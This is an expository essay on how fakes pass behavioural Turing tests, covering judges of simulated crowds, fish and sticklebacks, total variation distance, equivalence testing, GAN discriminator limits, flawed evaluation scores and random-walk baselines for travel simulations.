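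### Scores with two peaks

The average detection rate can also be 50% when every judge sees a difference between the human and the computer. Cenkner and colleagues give the example of videos in which people always turn clockwise first and the computer always turns anticlockwise first. Any judge could sort these videos perfectly into two groups but might have no idea which group was human. By guessing, about half of the judges would label every video correctly and the rest would label every video incorrectly, so the average would be 50%.

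The distribution of the judges' scores can show whether they were guessing or could sort the videos but not label them. Someone who guesses at 20 videos gets 10 right on average, and about 96% of guessers get between 6 and 14. Judges who can separate the two kinds of video but don't know which is which score near 0 or near 20, so their scores form two peaks. The researchers checked for this and found that A4's scores clustered around 10, much as they would with guessing. A1's scores were more spread out, and some of its judges labelled almost every video correctly.

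Two other features of the experiment make a hidden difference less likely for A4. Before each set, the judges watched videos they knew showed humans, so in the clockwise example they would have learned which turn was human. They also tended to do better in the second room than in the first, despite having no feedback, but not when judging A4. If some consistent habit had given A4 away, one might expect at least a few judges to discover it with practice.

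Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, found that judges could separate real crowds from simulated ones but could not tell which group was real. They used recordings of people crossing an open hall at the University of Edinburgh, made by a camera high above the floor. For each recording they ran a simulation with the same number of people, who arrived at similar intervals and used the doors in similar proportions. The simulations used the social force model, in which imaginary forces pull each pedestrian towards a destination and push them away from walls and other pedestrians. The simulated crowds also closely matched the real ones in the extent to which everyone headed in the same direction and in the average distance from each person to their nearest neighbour. The videos showed all the pedestrians as identical discs with an arrow for their heading.

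The researchers showed 384 students six pairs of videos side by side and asked which crowd in each pair was real. Guessing would give an average of three right answers, but the students averaged 1.6, or 27%. The most common score was zero, which about 140 students (36.46%) got, while 14 (3.65%) got every pair right. Guessing would have put about six students in each group, so many of those who scored zero could probably tell the crowds apart but mistook the fake one for the real one.

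These extreme scores also show that the judges differed from one another. If every student had had the same 27% chance of picking the real crowd in each pair, about 16% would have scored zero, less than half the observed share, and probably nobody would have scored six. The scores make more sense if many students could consistently tell the two kinds of crowd apart, but most of them mistook the fake crowds for the real ones and only a few labelled them correctly. However, everyone saw the same six pairs, so the result may partly depend on those particular crowds.

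In a second trial, 156 other students saw the same 12 videos one at a time and labelled each as real or simulated. They averaged 4.47 correct answers out of 12, or 37%. Webster and Amos conclude that identifying the real crowd is harder side by side, because students scored only 27% in that format. But 27% is further below chance than 37%. Seeing the crowds together probably made the difference easier to notice, so students with the wrong idea about real crowds made more mistakes.

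### The fish-school game

The crowd experiments followed the design of an online game in *A Turing test for collective motion* (Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter, 2015). The researchers filmed schools of Pacific blue-eyes, a small Australian fish, and fitted a model in which each simulated fish responds to others within a certain range. The model reproduced how closely the fish aligned with one another and how far apart they swam. When the researchers changed only the range, it also reproduced the differences between schools of small and large fish. They still wondered whether to be satisfied with a model that matched these statistics but did not look right.

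Players watched six pairs of videos of ten moving dots. In one video of each pair the dots followed the recorded paths of real fish, in the other they followed paths from the model, and players chose which school was real. Eighteen researchers who study collective motion could pick out the real fish at their first attempt. The 1,775 members of the public who played online did not consistently choose the real fish, but scores of zero and six were both more common than guessing would produce, so at least some of them could see a difference.

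The 119 people who played more than once did significantly better the second time. They also tended to repeat their earlier choices, whether they had picked the real fish or the model, though the correlation was weak (0.24). People who return to a game may be keener or more observant than those who leave after one try, so the improvement may not apply to everyone. Players with perfect scores said that the simulated schools differed from the real ones in the spacing of the fish and the smoothness of their paths.

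The fish-school game used only real schools and the fitted model, and the first crowd study used only real crowds and the social force model. Neither included a deliberately bad path. They did not need one for their main conclusion, because the judges could already tell real movement from simulated movement.

A fake could still have helped to explain the crowd results. Most of those judges preferred smooth, purposeful movement, so they might have liked discs gliding in straight lines from door to door at constant speed even more, though nobody seems to have tried this. If judges chose such a crude simulation over real crowds more often than they chose the social force model, they would evidently be judging by their own idea of how crowds behave.

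People mistook the simulation for the real crowd in 73% of comparisons, the same rate at which GPT-4.5 was mistaken for a human. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4.5's result as a success, whereas Webster and Amos say their simulations failed because people thought the real crowds were simulated. Both verdicts are reasonable, since a convincing crowd may be all a film-maker needs but is not enough for someone studying how pedestrians move.

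### What people expect of a crowd

The students' comments help explain why so many chose the wrong crowd. Webster and Amos found that 72 of them mentioned sudden or random changes of movement, usually as a sign of a simulation. Another 22 expected real people to avoid one another and simulated ones to collide. Seven thought that real people move with purpose or do not stand around. But only the real crowds contained groups standing still, and people in them often passed very close to one another. The simulated pedestrians moved smoothly and kept their distance because the simulation's rules push them apart and send them directly to their exits.

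Camera errors, as well as mistaken ideas about human behaviour, may have misled the judges. The camera sometimes misread a person's heading, which made the arrow flick rapidly between two directions. To make the videos comparable, the researchers gave each simulated pedestrian a 15% chance of a similar flick at every time step. They had no reliable measure of the errors in the real data, so they adjusted the simulation by eye until the two looked alike. They say that this had no effect on how people perceived the simulation, but they did not test a version without the flicks. If the real crowds still flickered more, some judges may have noticed the fault and taken it as a sign that the crowd was simulated.

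Amos and Webster (2022), in *Crowd-Sourced Identification of Characteristics of Collective Human Motion*, then tested whether seeing real crowds would correct people's expectations. They first asked 232 people recruited through social media to classify 12 videos online. Several months later, 50 of them returned, watched six videos that the researchers told them were real, and then classified 18 new ones. The returning judges' accuracy rose from 27% in the first test to 60% in the second.

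Only a third of the new videos were real, so a judge who called every video simulated would have scored 67%. The improvement does not seem to come from a bias towards that answer, because the judges recognised 63% of the videos from the social force model and 59% of those from a second simulation method, and the overall score implies that they recognised about 59% of the real ones. The scores were still very spread out, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with about 12 for guessing. Some judges had probably learned to recognise real crowds, while others still had the labels the wrong way round.

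The six training videos may not be the only reason people did better on the second test. After the first test, the website told each person how many real crowds they had identified correctly. Anyone who remembered a very low score had a good reason to reverse their answers the next time, even if they had learned nothing about crowds. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that returned for the second test without watching the videos.

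The researchers also asked the trained judges what had helped them to tell the crowds apart. The most common answers were that real crowds move unpredictably (21% of the remarks) and that simulated ones move smoothly (16%), and people who gave these answers had improved a great deal. Those who said that simulated pedestrians change speed or direction suddenly, or that real people avoid collisions, had tended to get worse. The evidence for particular traits is weak, because the published percentages imply only about 76 remarks, of which three mentioned sudden changes and four mentioned avoiding collisions. Amos and Webster also warn that the people who did best may simply have been better learners.

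They recommend that crowd simulations make individual paths somewhat less predictable and let people come closer together. These changes might well make a simulation more convincing to trained judges, but not necessarily a better account of pedestrians. People stop to talk, change their minds or turn back for something they have forgotten. A more sophisticated random walk, with swerves and pauses inserted at random, could look similar from 23 metres above and be accepted by judges without representing any of these reasons.

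### Sticklebacks choosing a companion

Human judges can misunderstand what animals or crowds normally do, which is one reason to let animals judge. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Simulating individual movement in fish*, used three-spined sticklebacks as judges. The researchers tracked 60 fish one at a time, recording each fish's position in three dimensions ten times a second for an hour. The fish typically swam forward in a fairly straight line, then stopped or changed direction. They turned more widely when moving slowly, and their speed at one moment strongly predicted their speed at the next. The researchers built a model that reproduced these patterns, then showed live sticklebacks two animated fish, one following a real path and the other a path from the model.

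A stickleback chose between the two animations by swimming into the zone in front of one of them. The researchers reasoned that if the model was good, the live fish would show no preference. They reported no significant preference, with a p-value of 0.860, which corresponds to a split of 17 to 15 among the 32 fish in this comparison.

This result could mean that the sticklebacks found the model convincing, but it could also mean that they couldn't see the animations clearly or would join any fish-shaped object. Pike and Burman therefore also had live fish choose between an animation that followed the model and one deliberately made to move in a way that looked stilted and unnatural to human observers. The fish significantly preferred the model (p = 0.002), which corresponds to a split of about 25 to 7. They could evidently see the animations well enough to respond to how they moved, so the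 test could detect a bad imitation.

This control makes the lack of preference between the model and real movement more informative, but it doesn't rule out a weaker preference. The 17 to 15 split among 32 fish is compatible with anything from about 36% to 69% of all sticklebacks preferring the animation that 17 of them chose. At least 23 fish would have had to choose the same animation for the result to be statistically significant. If 65% of sticklebacks really preferred natural movement to the model's, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about three times out of four. The fish rejected an obviously stilted path, but a subtler fake, such as one with realistic speeds but no connection between speed and turning, would have shown more about what they could detect.

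The problem of scores with two peaks also applies to the fish. Each comparison uses only the fish's first choices, so it cannot show whether an individual would choose the same way again. Half of the sticklebacks might consistently prefer real movement and half the model's, perhaps because bold and timid fish like different companions. The researchers would have to test each fish several times to find out, just as the human judges in the other studies each made many choices.

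The time fish took to choose was a much less sensitive measure than which animation they chose. Fish took about 11 seconds to join the model and about 12 to join the real path, which was not a significant difference. When the model was paired with the stilted path, fish took about 11 seconds to join the model and nine to join the stilted path, again not a significant difference. Only a few fish chose the stilted path, so that comparison is weak. But since response times did not clearly separate even the stilted path from the model, the similar times for the model and the real path are little evidence that the model moves realistically.

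A preference is not quite the same as a judgement about what is real. A stickleback might notice a difference between two companions and not care about it. It might also avoid the stilted animation for reasons other than its being artificial. Pike and Burman suggest that odd movement could signal a nearby predator, poor nutrition or parasites. In that case the fish would be treating the fake as an unhealthy or frightened stickleback, much as the psychiatrists seem to have treated RANDOM-PARRY as a very disturbed patient. But because sticklebacks prefer to avoid such companions, their choices show that they have noticed something wrong, which the psychiatrists' answers to the machine-question did not.

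Other experiments with fish show that a fake's success depends on what the animal has to do. *The Logic of Interactive Biorobotics* (2020) describes a study by Ruberto and colleagues in which zebrafish could approach a robotic replica through a transparent panel. The replica attracted them when it looked like a fish and moved in three dimensions. It did not attract them when the researchers took away its visual appearance or kept it still, which made it a very simple fake.

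A moving fake can be almost as simple and still succeed. In *An open-source closed-loop Virtual Reality system to investigate social interactions* (2026), a projected fish swam at constant speed around a bowl, either in circles or along the petal-shaped loops of a rose curve. Live fish stayed close and followed it as they would a real companion. If a behavioural Turing test counted following as success, a projected fish that only swam in circles would have passed. But in the trials described, the live fish had only one companion available, so their behaviour does not show whether they would have left it for one that swam normally.

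## Why a fake can pass: the statistics of indistinguishability

A perfect judge knows how often the fake and the real agent each produce every behaviour that the test can show. No one shown the same material can achieve a higher detection rate, but even this judge makes mistakes if the fake sometimes does the same things as the real agent. The detection rate falls as their behaviour overlaps more in what the judge sees, so even a very crude fake can pass a test that shows too little.

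### The best possible judge

Suppose a walker steps left or right along a line. It repeats its last step with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses. The fake chooses each step by tossing a fair coin. The judge sees two successive steps, which are equally likely to come from the walker or the fake.

| Source | left, left | right, right | left, right | right, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
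| Coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best judge picks whichever source produces the observed pair more often, so it answers "walker" after a repeat and "coin" after a reversal. It is right for 90% of the walker's pairs and 50% of the coin's, a detection rate of 70%.

The same reasoning works for any behaviour. Let S be the set of behaviours that the judge calls real, P(S) the probability that the real agent's behaviour falls in that set, and Q(S) the probability that the fake's does. When real and fake samples are equally common, the detection rate is

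½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ (P(S) − Q(S)).

The best judge chooses S to make P(S) − Q(S) as large as possible. Statisticians call this largest difference the total variation distance, or TV. It runs from 0, when the two sources behave identically, to 1, when they never do the same thing. The best possible detection rate is therefore ½ + TV/2. In the example, TV is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which gives 70% again. *PacGAN* (2017) uses an equivalent result to analyse generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one program learns to produce imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them.

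The formula also sets a lower limit on accuracy. A judge who scored 30% could score 70% by reversing every answer, so no judge can fall below ½ − TV/2. Webster and Amos's students labelled 37% of single crowd videos correctly, which implies a TV of at least 0.26 for those videos, ignoring sampling error.

More evidence raises the best rate quickly. Suppose the judge sees ten independent pairs, all from the same source. On average, the walker repeats its step in nine of them and the coin in five. The judge does best by answering "walker" when there are eight or more repeats. The walker produces that many 93% of the time and the coin 5.5% of the time, so the judge is right about 94% of the time. If the judge could compare ten pairs from the walker with ten from the coin side by side, the rate would rise to about 98%.

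### What the judge does not see

If the judge sees only single steps, each from a different walk, the best detection rate is 50%. The walker and the coin both go left half the time, so even a million such steps would not help.

This is an extreme case of the data-processing inequality. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, explains it as the rule that processing the data from two sources cannot make the sources easier to tell apart. A judge with the full recording can do anything that a judge with a summary can do, by computing the summary and ignoring the rest. Reducing what the judge sees can therefore lower TV but cannot raise it. If the judge sees little enough, TV falls to zero and any fake passes, as it would in Cenkner and colleagues' example of a light that shows only when someone is typing.

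The inequality applies to the best judge, and real judges can do better when they see less. If some students in the crowd study took the flickering arrows as a sign of simulation, removing the arrows might have improved their scores.

Another fake, the sentry, shows that extra data helps only if it includes a feature that distinguishes the fake. The sentry repeatedly paces ten steps to the right and then ten to the left, and the judge starts watching at a random moment. Like the walker, it repeats its last step nine times out of ten, so a single pair of successive steps has the same distribution for both. But any eleven successive steps by the sentry contain exactly one reversal, while this is true of the walker only 39% of the time. The table gives the best possible detection rate for each fake.

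| What the judge sees | Coin against walker | Sentry against walker |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 50% |
| One pair of successive steps | 70% | 50% |
| Ten independent pairs | 94% | 50% |
| Eleven successive steps of one walk | 94% | 81% |

A fake passes any test that measures only features the fake matches. If researchers tested only the coin, they would find that ten independent pairs make a sensitive test, and might then accept the sentry as a good model of the walker. RANDOM-PARRY likewise matched PARRY's individual sentences and differed only in how its sentences followed from the questions.

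Two fakes that are equally hard to detect from one sample can also differ greatly in how hard they are to detect from several. *PacGAN* gives an example in which the real source produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first fake never produces a number below 0.2, and the second produces numbers in the upper half 70% of the time instead of 50%. Both have a TV of 0.2, so the best judge of a single number is right 60% of the time against either. With ten numbers from the same source, the best judge is right 95% of the time against the first fake but only 74% against the second. A batch containing a number below 0.2 cannot come from the first fake, and 89% of real batches of ten contain one. A fake that never does something common is therefore much easier to catch in a long test than its results in a short one suggest.

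### A chance result is not proof of equality

A study can only estimate the detection rate from a limited number of judgements. For RANDOM-PARRY, 34 of 69 answers were right, or 49.3%. The standard error, which measures the typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p from n independent judgements. Here it is √(0.493 × 0.507 / 69) = 0.060. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 37% to 61%.

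Judges would have to get at least 44 of the 69 answers right for a two-sided test at the 5% level to show that they did better than chance. If their true detection rate were 60%, they would get that many right only about three times in ten.

Researchers who want to claim that judges cannot tell two sources apart should instead use an equivalence test. With a margin of five percentage points, they must show that the detection rate lies between 45% and 55%. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. Both succeed if the observed rate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit.

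Now suppose the true rate is exactly 50%, which makes the standard error 0.5/√n. Nine times out of ten, the observed rate will fall within 1.645 standard errors of 50%. To have a 90% chance of success, the study needs a margin wide enough for this sampling error plus the 1.645 standard errors that the tests require:

0.05 = (1.645 + 1.645) × 0.5/√n

This gives √n = 32.9, so n is roughly 1,080 independent judgements. In a study of that size, the observed rate would have to fall between about 47.5% and 52.5%.

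Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of judgements needed, to about 4,330. With the original margin, a study needs about 2,400 judgements if the true rate is 52%, because the observed rate will tend to fall closer to the margin's upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent, which they usually are not when one person labels many recordings. If each judge labels 40 recordings and any two answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the study needs nearly three times as many judgements as the calculation gives.

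Two sources can pass an equivalence test and still behave differently. The judges may have seen too little behaviour to notice the difference, or they may have sorted the samples correctly into two groups but disagreed about which group was real.

### Judges of limited capacity

A judge can also miss a difference that is plainly visible in the data if it has no rule that would detect it. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for discriminators, which act as the judges here, by examining how varied a fake's output must be to deceive every discriminator of a given size.

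Their fake stores m randomly chosen examples of real behaviour and replays one of them each time. It can never produce anything else, so if the real source has a continuous range of outputs, the total variation distance between the two is 1 and the best possible judge would always be right.

A discriminator with p parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its verdicts, may still fail. Arora and colleagues show that if m is at least about p/ε², times a constant and a logarithmic factor, then almost certainly every discriminator of that size has average outputs for the fake and the real source that differ by at most ε. If those outputs are its probabilities of answering "real", its detection rate is at most ½ + ε/2.

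This works because a discriminator with p parameters can follow only a limited number of substantially different rules. For any one rule, the average over a large random sample of real behaviour is very likely to be close to the average over all real behaviour. With enough stored examples, this holds for all the rules at once. Training the discriminator on more real samples does not help, because its size limits which rules it can follow.

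The theorem assumes that the discriminator's outputs are bounded, that they change smoothly as its parameters change, and that it scores one sample at a time. A judge who saw many outputs together could look for exact repeats, and even a fake with a million stored examples would probably repeat itself within about 1,200 outputs.

The number of stored examples is small only compared with the variety of the real data. For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is already 100 million, before the other factors, so the theorem does not show that a handful of recordings would deceive a large classifier. It shows that every judge of a given size can fail to tell the fake from the real agent even when the two differ as much as possible. Arora and colleagues suggest that the same could apply to people looking at images, if human vision works like a network of moderate size.

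Later work found conditions under which ordinary training produces an imitation that limited judges cannot detect. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The judges see the start of a real document, followed by k tokens from either that document or the model.

One example is a trigram model, which chooses each word based only on the two before it. A judge who sees four or more tokens at a time can easily distinguish its output from grammatical text. The sentry has the same weakness, since it matches the walker over two steps but not over eleven.

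Cao and Vempala prove that a model trained to minimise its prediction error can avoid detection by any judge up to a chosen size, over windows of any chosen length k. They argue that a successful judge could be used to improve the model. If the judge detects a pattern that the model produces too often, making that pattern less likely reduces the prediction error. So if a slightly larger model cannot reduce the error appreciably, no judge up to the chosen size has more than a small advantage in telling the model's output from the real thing.

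The proof concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a running memory. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest error for its size, which practical training may not do. The required size of the network grows only moderately with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially. The result also does not establish what a larger judge, or one with a longer window, would detect.

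### A fake that outscored real data

When fakes are judged by a numerical score, a fake may score higher than the real data. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a simple fake that did.

They examined the Parzen window estimate, a score researchers were using to evaluate programs that generate images. To calculate it, one places a small bell-shaped cloud of probability around each image in a generated set, then measures how much probability the clouds assign to real test images. A high score is supposed to mean that the program has learned the distribution of real images.

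To make their fake, Theis and colleagues sorted pictures of handwritten digits into 10,000 clusters of similar images and averaged each cluster. The fake picked one of these averages at random each time. It scored 313, higher than both real images from the training set (243) and a GAN (225). The averages probably did well because each lies near the middle of many similar images, while individual real images vary around that middle. The score therefore favoured being typical more than being realistic. Because the fake, a negative control, outscored the real images, the positive control, the score is not a valid measure of realism.

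Theis and colleagues also show that a more respected measure, the average log-likelihood, can be a very poor guide to how the output looks. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to real data, so values closer to zero are better here. Suppose a fake behaves like the walker in one walk out of 100 and tosses coins in the other 99. Over 1,000 opportunities to repeat or reverse, a perfect model of the walker scores about −325 on average and the coin about −693. The mixed fake scores no worse than −330, because mixing in the coin lowers its score by at most the logarithm of 100, or 4.6. Yet a judge who watched whole walks would correctly tell the fake from the walker about 99.5% of the time.

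Conversely, a program that replays stored images produces convincing pictures but assigns almost no probability to real images it has not stored. Theis and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood, Parzen estimates and visual quality are largely independent when the data have many dimensions, and that researchers should evaluate a model for its intended use. The 2018 review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* repeats their criticism of Parzen estimates. It also reports that annealed importance sampling, another way of estimating log-likelihood, was about 100 times more accurate. But the mixed fake would still get a good score even if log-likelihood were measured exactly.

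### Judges who intervene

A judge who can intervene can expose differences that a recording may not show. Suppose a new fake exactly copies the walker's habit of repeating its steps but ignores obstacles. On an empty line, the two behave identically, so no amount of watching will distinguish them. If the judge blocks the next step, the real walker always turns round, but the fake does so only 10% of the time. This single intervention raises TV from 0 to 0.9 and the best detection rate from 50% to 95%.

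This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the judge has produced new data instead of processing the old. Each way of questioning or disturbing an agent produces its own pair of distributions, with its own TV. A judge who can choose among these ways, and can also recreate the recorded conditions, can do at least as well as one who only watches.

*Generalizing GANs* (Groß, Gu and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with discriminators that act as interrogators. In one experiment, the real agent was a simulated animal with four internal states, each with its own speed. The discriminator could set a stimulus to low or high at each of 100 time steps. To move the animal into a higher state, the discriminator had to apply the right stimulus until the animal changed state, then switch the stimulus immediately. Otherwise the animal fell back. Under the right stimulus, the animal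 changed state with probability 0.1 at each step.

The researchers let models of the animal and discriminators evolve in competition. In 20 runs where the discriminators controlled the stimulus, the models recovered all the animal's hidden settings accurately. They did not recover them all accurately in two comparison conditions where the stimulus changed at random, even when the discriminators could see it. Random changes seldom came at the right moment to reveal the higher states, so they rarely exposed an inaccurate model of those states.

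In the other experiment, a simulated robot had to discover where its eight distance sensors were. The discriminators saw the sensor readings, controlled the wheels, and judged whether the sensors were in their real positions or in those proposed by a model. They were right in 69.45% of 2,000 trials. When the researchers repeated the trials with the wheels following previously recorded movements, regardless of the sensor readings, the rate fell to 58.60%. The discriminators had therefore benefited from reacting to what they sensed, as well as from moving in informative ways. However, they had evolved while controlling the robot, so some of the drop may be due to their unfamiliarity with recorded movements.

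Interaction helped the models learn only some of the sensors' properties. They learned which way the sensors pointed only when discriminators controlled the robot, and they did not accurately estimate the sensors' distances from its centre in any condition. Groß and colleagues say that interaction may be unnecessary for some tasks, such as generating realistic photographs. Judges must also know what to try, and the students in *Judging the Judges* gained little from being able to ask their own questions.

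Questions can be especially effective when their answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Cao and Vempala give the example of finding the prime factors of a large number. A judge who cannot find the factors can still multiply the proposed ones together to check the answer, so the judge can be much less capable than the agent under test.

### Combining several scores

One feature can miss a fake, so an obvious remedy is to use several. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) develops a test of this kind that a program can use to check whether its model of another agent is right. At every step, the model gives a probability for each action the agent might take. The test scores the agent's real actions against these probabilities, and does the same for many sequences of actions that it generates from the model. If the real actions score very differently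 from the generated ones, the test rejects the model.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. The first compares the probability of the action taken with that of the most likely action. The second measures how close, on average, the chosen action's probability is to those of the alternatives. The third, the frequency score, compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often the model predicted it.

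They tried the test on agents whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. The frequency score alone was very poor at rejecting wrong models, because over 10,000 steps every such agent takes each action about equally often. Comparing the walker and the coin by their histograms fails for the same reason. Adding either of the other scores largely solved the problem, although one combination needed much more evidence when there were many possible actions.

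When the agents adapted to their partner's behaviour, the test often accepted wrong models of them, no matter which scores it used or how many, because the partner's actions never led to the situations in which model and agent differed. When the researchers had the partner act at random, more of those situations arose and the test became significantly more accurate. This was still not enough for some agents controlled by neural networks, partly because the wrong models differed from them only by tiny amounts.

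The coin and the walker show that even a combination of scores can miss a wrong model. Suppose the model under test describes the walker, but the agent is tossing a coin. The score that compares each action with the most likely one averages about 0.91 for a real walker and 0.56 for the coin, so the difference is easy to detect. Now suppose the agent is the walker and the model under test is the coin. The coin gives left and right equal probability at every step, so this score is 1 whatever the walker does, and so is the score that compares the chosen action with the alternatives. The frequency score doesn't reveal the difference either, because the walker goes left and right equally often in the long run. A test that combines all three scores could therefore easily accept the coin as a model of the walker, although counting repeated steps would quickly show that the model was wrong.

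## Random walks and other trivial baselines in statistical comparisons

Researchers who simulate travel or traffic usually compute the same features for real and simulated behaviour, such as the length of each trip, and measure how much the results differ. A fixed formula takes the place of a human judge. It can process far more data than a person could watch, but unlike a trained classifier, it does not search for differences.

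Such a comparison also lacks an obvious reference point like the 50% detection rate of a judge who guesses. A realism score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what real behaviour and a trivial fake would score on the same scale.

### Paths through Paris

*Do simulated agents move like people?* (LaRock, Zhang and Hackl, 2026) asked whether simulated travellers can stand in for real ones in research on topics such as congestion or the spread of disease. The real data came from 3,320 residents of the Paris region, who carried GPS devices for a week. The simulated data came from MATSim, a program whose agents have daily plans derived from census and survey data. Cleaning left 50,661 observed and 53,716 simulated paths by car, bus, bicycle or foot. Each path was a sequence of nodes, mostly junctions, in the same road network.

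For every path, the researchers also built a random walk and a shortest path. The random walk starts at the same node as the original and has the same number of nodes. It chooses each step with equal probability from the nodes it can reach directly, so on a two-way street it can return to the node it just left. The shortest path connects the original's start and end nodes by the route with the lowest total edge weight. The researchers made one set of baselines from the observed paths and another from the simulated ones.

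Both baselines therefore inherit something from the data. The random walks have realistic starting points and lengths but no destinations, while the shortest paths have realistic starting points and destinations but not lengths. No comparison of path lengths could expose the random walks, because the researchers copied the lengths from the originals. (Small differences remain because they later removed nodes that only trace the shape of a road.)

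LaRock and colleagues use the baselines as "reference points". They set no pass mark and do not ask whether a random walk could be mistaken for a traveller, but their results show which features would have made each baseline fail such a test.

One such feature is the number of distinct sequences of a given length. This number peaks at a length of 27 nodes for observed travel, 39 for simulated travel, 7 for the random walks and 17 for the shortest paths.

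Two opposing effects determine the length at which the number of distinct sequences peaks. Longer sequences are less likely to recur, which raises the count, but each path contains fewer of them. A path of 51 nodes, the median for observed travel, contains 45 sequences of length 7 and only 25 of length 27. Random walks are so erratic that almost every sequence is unique once it reaches a modest length, and beyond that point greater length only reduces the count. Travellers share main roads, so their sequences still recur at greater lengths. The count for simulated paths peaks at a greater length than the others, even though these paths are shorter, with a median of 39 nodes. This suggests that they share more of their routes.

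The position of the peak clearly rules out the random walks, but it is a poor measure of realism. The shortest paths miss the observed value by 10 nodes and the simulation by 12, although the simulation is closer in ratio terms. A generator could also reach 27 by combining the wrong path lengths with the wrong amount of repetition.

The researchers therefore also measured repetition directly, using the repeat fraction 1 − U/T, where T is the number of sequences of a given length in a set of paths and U is the number of different sequences among them. As the sequences get longer, this fraction quickly falls almost to zero for random walks. It stays much higher for shortest paths, because a short route often forms part of a longer one. For observed travel it keeps falling, but for simulated travel it rises again among the longest sequences.

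LaRock and colleagues warn against adding random detours to a simulation that is too repetitive. The detours would make its routes more varied and so improve this score, but they would do it by making the agents behave more like random walks. An unusual trip can be purposeful and even routine for the person making it, so a realistic simulation needs agents with more varied reasons for travelling.

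### Coverage and prediction

Observed travellers visited about 45% of the network's nodes, while simulated travellers visited 36%, even though there were more simulated paths. Of the nodes that either group visited, 55% were visited by both. The simulation overlapped more with its own shortest-path baseline, at 63%, than with the observed travellers.

Part of that overlap arises because MATSim does not record routes for walkers and cyclists, so LaRock and colleagues filled in the shortest path between each start and end. These trips make up 37% of the simulated paths, and for them the simulation and the baseline are nearly identical. They mention the reconstruction as a limitation, especially for their results on prediction, but it affects any comparison between the simulation and the shortest paths.

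The predictability test counts which node most often follows each sequence in half of the paths, then uses these counts to predict every next node in the other half. For both observed and simulated travel, predictions became much more accurate when they used the last two nodes instead of one, and longer histories added little. The last two nodes show the direction of travel, and travellers seldom turn straight back. A random walk is as likely to turn back as to take any other road, so knowing its earlier nodes hardly helps and predictions remain inaccurate.

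The researchers take this shared short-range memory as evidence that the simulation captures more than the layout of the roads. The random walks support this, because they use the same roads but lack the memory. But predictions for the shortest paths improve in a similar way, and so probably would predictions for any program that sends agents to a destination by a sensible route. Finding this memory therefore rules out aimless movement but not much else.

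Simulated travel was also about 10 percentage points more predictable than observed travel when the predictions used two nodes. Much of this difference may come from the mix of transport. Buses make up 20% of the simulated paths but 5% of the observed ones, and simulated buses were 21 points more predictable than observed ones. Simulated trips were only 5 points more predictable for cars and other private vehicles, and they were less predictable by 1 point for walking and 27 for cycling. The average of these four differences, weighted by the number of observed paths of each kind, is close to zero. This average is rough because the accuracy figures count steps, not paths, and long car trips contribute more steps. Even so, the 10-point gap is not good evidence of a general difference between real and simulated people.

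The table shows how the two baselines would fare on each feature.

| Feature | Random walk | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same by construction | Same by construction |
| Destinations | Differ | Same by construction |
| Nodes per path | Nearly the same by construction | Fewer |
| Length with most distinct sequences (27 in observed travel) | 7 | 17 |
| Repetition | Almost none beyond short sequences | Persists in long sequences |
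| Better prediction from two nodes than from one | Very little | Similar to real travel |

The random walk would pass a comparison of only starting points and path lengths, and the shortest path would pass a comparison of only starting points, destinations and the benefit of a second node. Neither baseline passes on every feature, which is reassuring about the full set, but random walks are easy to detect. They double back so often that even the straight-line distance between start and finish would probably reveal them.

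LaRock and colleagues suggest more demanding baselines, including random walks with memory. A walk that chose each step according to how often real travellers took it after the same two nodes would match the observed predictability almost by construction, but it would have no destination. Including it in the comparison would show whether the other features reveal that lack. The present random walks cannot show this because they differ from people in so many other ways.

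### A simple generator among deep models

Programs that generate artificial trips are often compared without any trivial fake. *CityTrajBench* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators on vehicle records from Porto, Chengdu and Shanghai, but did not include a random walk. Six of the generators are neural networks, and the seventh and simplest is a first-order Markov chain, which chooses each move from the current position alone. The chain is a useful baseline, but it isn't a trivial fake in the way a random walk is, because it learns its moves from real trips.

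In Porto, the Markov chain reproduced where trips start and end better than any of the neural networks. Its error was 0.066, compared with 0.080 for the next best, where zero means identical distributions. In all three cities, it also came closest to the real distribution of distances between successive points. Doing well on these two measures therefore wouldn't show that a neural network can do more than a memoryless generator.

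Comparing whole routes distinguished the generators much better. For each generated trip, the researchers found a similar real one and measured the distance between them after stretching them to align as well as possible. In Porto the median distance was 92 for the Markov chain and 16 for DiffTraj, the best of the neural networks. A Markov chain can produce a series of plausible moves that don't form a plausible journey, much as the coin-tossing fake in the earlier example matched the walker's individual steps.

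The ranking was different in Shanghai, where there were about 40,000 trips instead of more than 500,000. The Markov chain's median distance there was 67, better than four of the six neural networks. Without this baseline, readers might have missed that those four did worse than a much simpler method.

Two other features of the benchmark could help a crude fake. Before scoring, the researchers moved every generated point to the nearest road, which would make even randomly scattered points appear to follow the streets. They also compared each generated trip with a similar real one, so a program that replayed stored trips would probably score very well on route shape. The main results give no scores for a second sample of real trips, which would show how small these distances can reasonably get.

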